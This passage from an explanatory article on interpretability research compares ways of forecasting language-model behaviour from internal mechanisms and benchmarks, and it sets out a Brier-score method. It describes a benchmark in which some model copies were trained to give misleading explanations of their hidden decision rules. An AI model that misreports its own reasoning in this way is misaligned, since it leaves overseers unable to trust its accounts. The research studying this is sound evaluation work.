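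Huang and colleagues also used AUC-ROC to measure how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones. Counterfactual simulation came first on eight of the ten shifts and improved the average AUC-ROC across all ten by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Those baselines used the model's confidence in its output or probes placed without regard to the mechanism. Value probing was less reliable than counterfactual simulation and only occasionally competitive.

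Counterfactual simulation had the largest advantage where the shift reduced the model's accuracy most. In the city task, the researchers varied the country of the two example cities in the prompt. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89% of answers right, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score were both at about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

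Some of the improvement comes from the choice of place in the model, and some comes from the simulation itself. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary probes, which learn to separate right answers from wrong ones, at different places in the model. On familiar prompts, probes at the end of the prompt averaged 0.88 over the five tasks, and probes at the causally relevant places averaged 0.90. On unfamiliar prompts, the averages fell to 0.71 and 0.78. Using the causally relevant places therefore helped more on unfamiliar prompts, but it didn't prevent a large drop.

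Some signals in early layers had a strong causal effect but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. Swapping them changed the output almost exactly as the mechanism implied. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these signals easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

Huang and colleagues found that causally relevant signals forecast best, while Li and colleagues found that a signal can forecast a behaviour without contributing to it. These findings are compatible because the two studies made different kinds of forecast.

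Li and colleagues compared many networks. A head can indicate how a network's training turned out even if the head does nothing to produce the behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared many prompts in a single model, so there were no differences in training for a signal to reflect. Their method needs a signal that changes when the model starts to go wrong, and a signal that the model uses to produce its answer is a natural candidate.

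They also had more information, because they ran the model on each unfamiliar prompt and read its internal signals. They only had to predict whether the answer was correct, while Li and colleagues had to forecast a whole class of behaviour from familiar inputs alone. That is closer to what people want before releasing a model. But Li and colleagues' approach needs a large population of comparable networks, which nobody has for a leading language model.

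The causal tests also differed. Flattening all the attention in a network disturbs many things at once, whereas Huang and colleagues swapped signals in a small part of one layer. Researchers could separate these explanations by running both kinds of forecast on the same networks, with signals chosen in advance to be causal or merely correlated.

### Is a correct forecast enough?

Researchers disagree about whether correct forecasts are all that matters. In an online discussion of the study *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a reader cared about an unfaithful circuit only to the extent that it led to wrong predictions on out-of-distribution inputs. Georg Lange, who co-wrote the study, replied that faithfulness is a stronger claim than correct prediction, because two models can multiply any two numbers correctly by different procedures, such as repeated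 addition and the method taught in school.

Li and colleagues give the fullest defence of the predictive goal, which they link to instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations. Forecasts are easy to check, and other sciences routinely rely on correlations, such as the link geneticists have found between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Interventions can also mislead, since editing a gene to see what it does can trigger a cell's defences against tumours and distort the experiment. If an explanation predicts every output that anybody will ever see, it is hard to say what harm its errors could do.

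The best reply is that people also want to change models. Suppose a developer wants a network to follow the nesting rule more strictly and strengthens its sign-matching heads, because networks with such heads tend to nest well. Flattening attention in these networks improved their nesting, so strengthening the heads would probably make it worse. The heads are useful for predicting which networks nest well, but not for deciding how to edit them. Forecasts based on correlation may also fail if developers start training networks to show the predictive pattern, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

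*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or detecting men. Both explanations fit the data, but they make different predictions about a sentence that calls the doctor a woman. A developer needs to test such a sentence before deciding whether to correct the neuron.

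Much of the dispute disappears if forecasts can cover experiments inside the model as well as new inputs. The forecasts for the two multiplication procedures would then differ, because damaging the part that carries digits would break only one of them. The rest of the dispute depends on what the explanation is for. Good forecasts of outputs are enough for choosing between two models or deciding which answers a person should check, but editing a model, removing a bias or showing that the model doesn't use a protected characteristic requires knowing how it works.

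### Benchmarks that compare forecasts with a baseline

A forecast can be accurate without the explanation's help, so it needs to be compared with a forecast made without the explanation. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this comparison. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. Some copies learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

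A stronger language model saw ten of a copy's decisions, wrote down a rule, and had another model apply it to 90 further inputs. It could also receive the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly:

| Information beyond the ten decisions | Copies with no explanation | Honest copies | Misleading copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
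| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance of each field, from gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradient methods were the only internal tools that reliably helped. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores mostly reflected whether a field mattered to the decision, while several other tools' scores mostly reflected which field it was. But a simple program that was given the general form of the rules, and took a vote among the rules that fitted the ten decisions, was competitive with the gradient methods. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5. The further inputs came from the same source as the first ten, so the benchmark tests forecasts only on unseen cases of the same kind.

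The same comparison can show when written explanations are unhelpful. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models predicted how another model would respond to altered prompts, with and without that model's explanation of its original response. The ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. Training the model to explain itself helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because its explanations became confident and specific while often being wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict the answer without using the explanation, so the baseline has to use the same predictor.

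*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different numbers. The 30 problems in the final test are secret. In the organisers' trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of the model's internal signals was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Entrants may use either kind of information, so a winning entry won't necessarily show that understanding the mechanism helped. The organisers plan to discuss the results at a workshop in December 2026.

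### How to run a forecast

Researchers can apply the same approach to a single explanation:

1. Choose inputs on which the explanation and its rivals disagree. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying models during training, recommends shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts.
2. Before running the model, record a probability for each possible output and the score that would count as failure. Include "something else" as an option, since a model may follow a rule that nobody has thought of, as the first-symbol networks did.
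3. Have the same forecaster predict the same outputs from the same examples without the explanation. Add cheap forecasts based on the model's confidence, its training settings or its most common answer.
4. Ask somebody else to run the model, and report every forecast.

For yes-or-no outputs, the Brier score is a suitable measure of error:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the model says yes and 0 if it says no. The value of the explanation is then

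skill = 1 − (Brier score with the explanation) / (Brier score of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline forecast is a 50% chance of "yes" on each of 20 inputs, so its Brier score is 0.25. The explanation implies a 90% chance on each. If the model outputs "yes" on 17 inputs, the explanation's Brier score is 0.13 and its skill is 0.48. If the model outputs "yes" on only 12, the Brier score is 0.33 and the skill is −0.32, so the forecaster would have done better without the explanation.

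Researchers can overstate their evidence by counting every input as a separate success. If a bracket network follows the counting rule, a researcher who guesses that rule will correctly forecast its behaviour on all 1,000 unfamiliar strings. That is closer to one success than to 1,000, so researchers should count how many separate rules, models or kinds of shift they forecast correctly.
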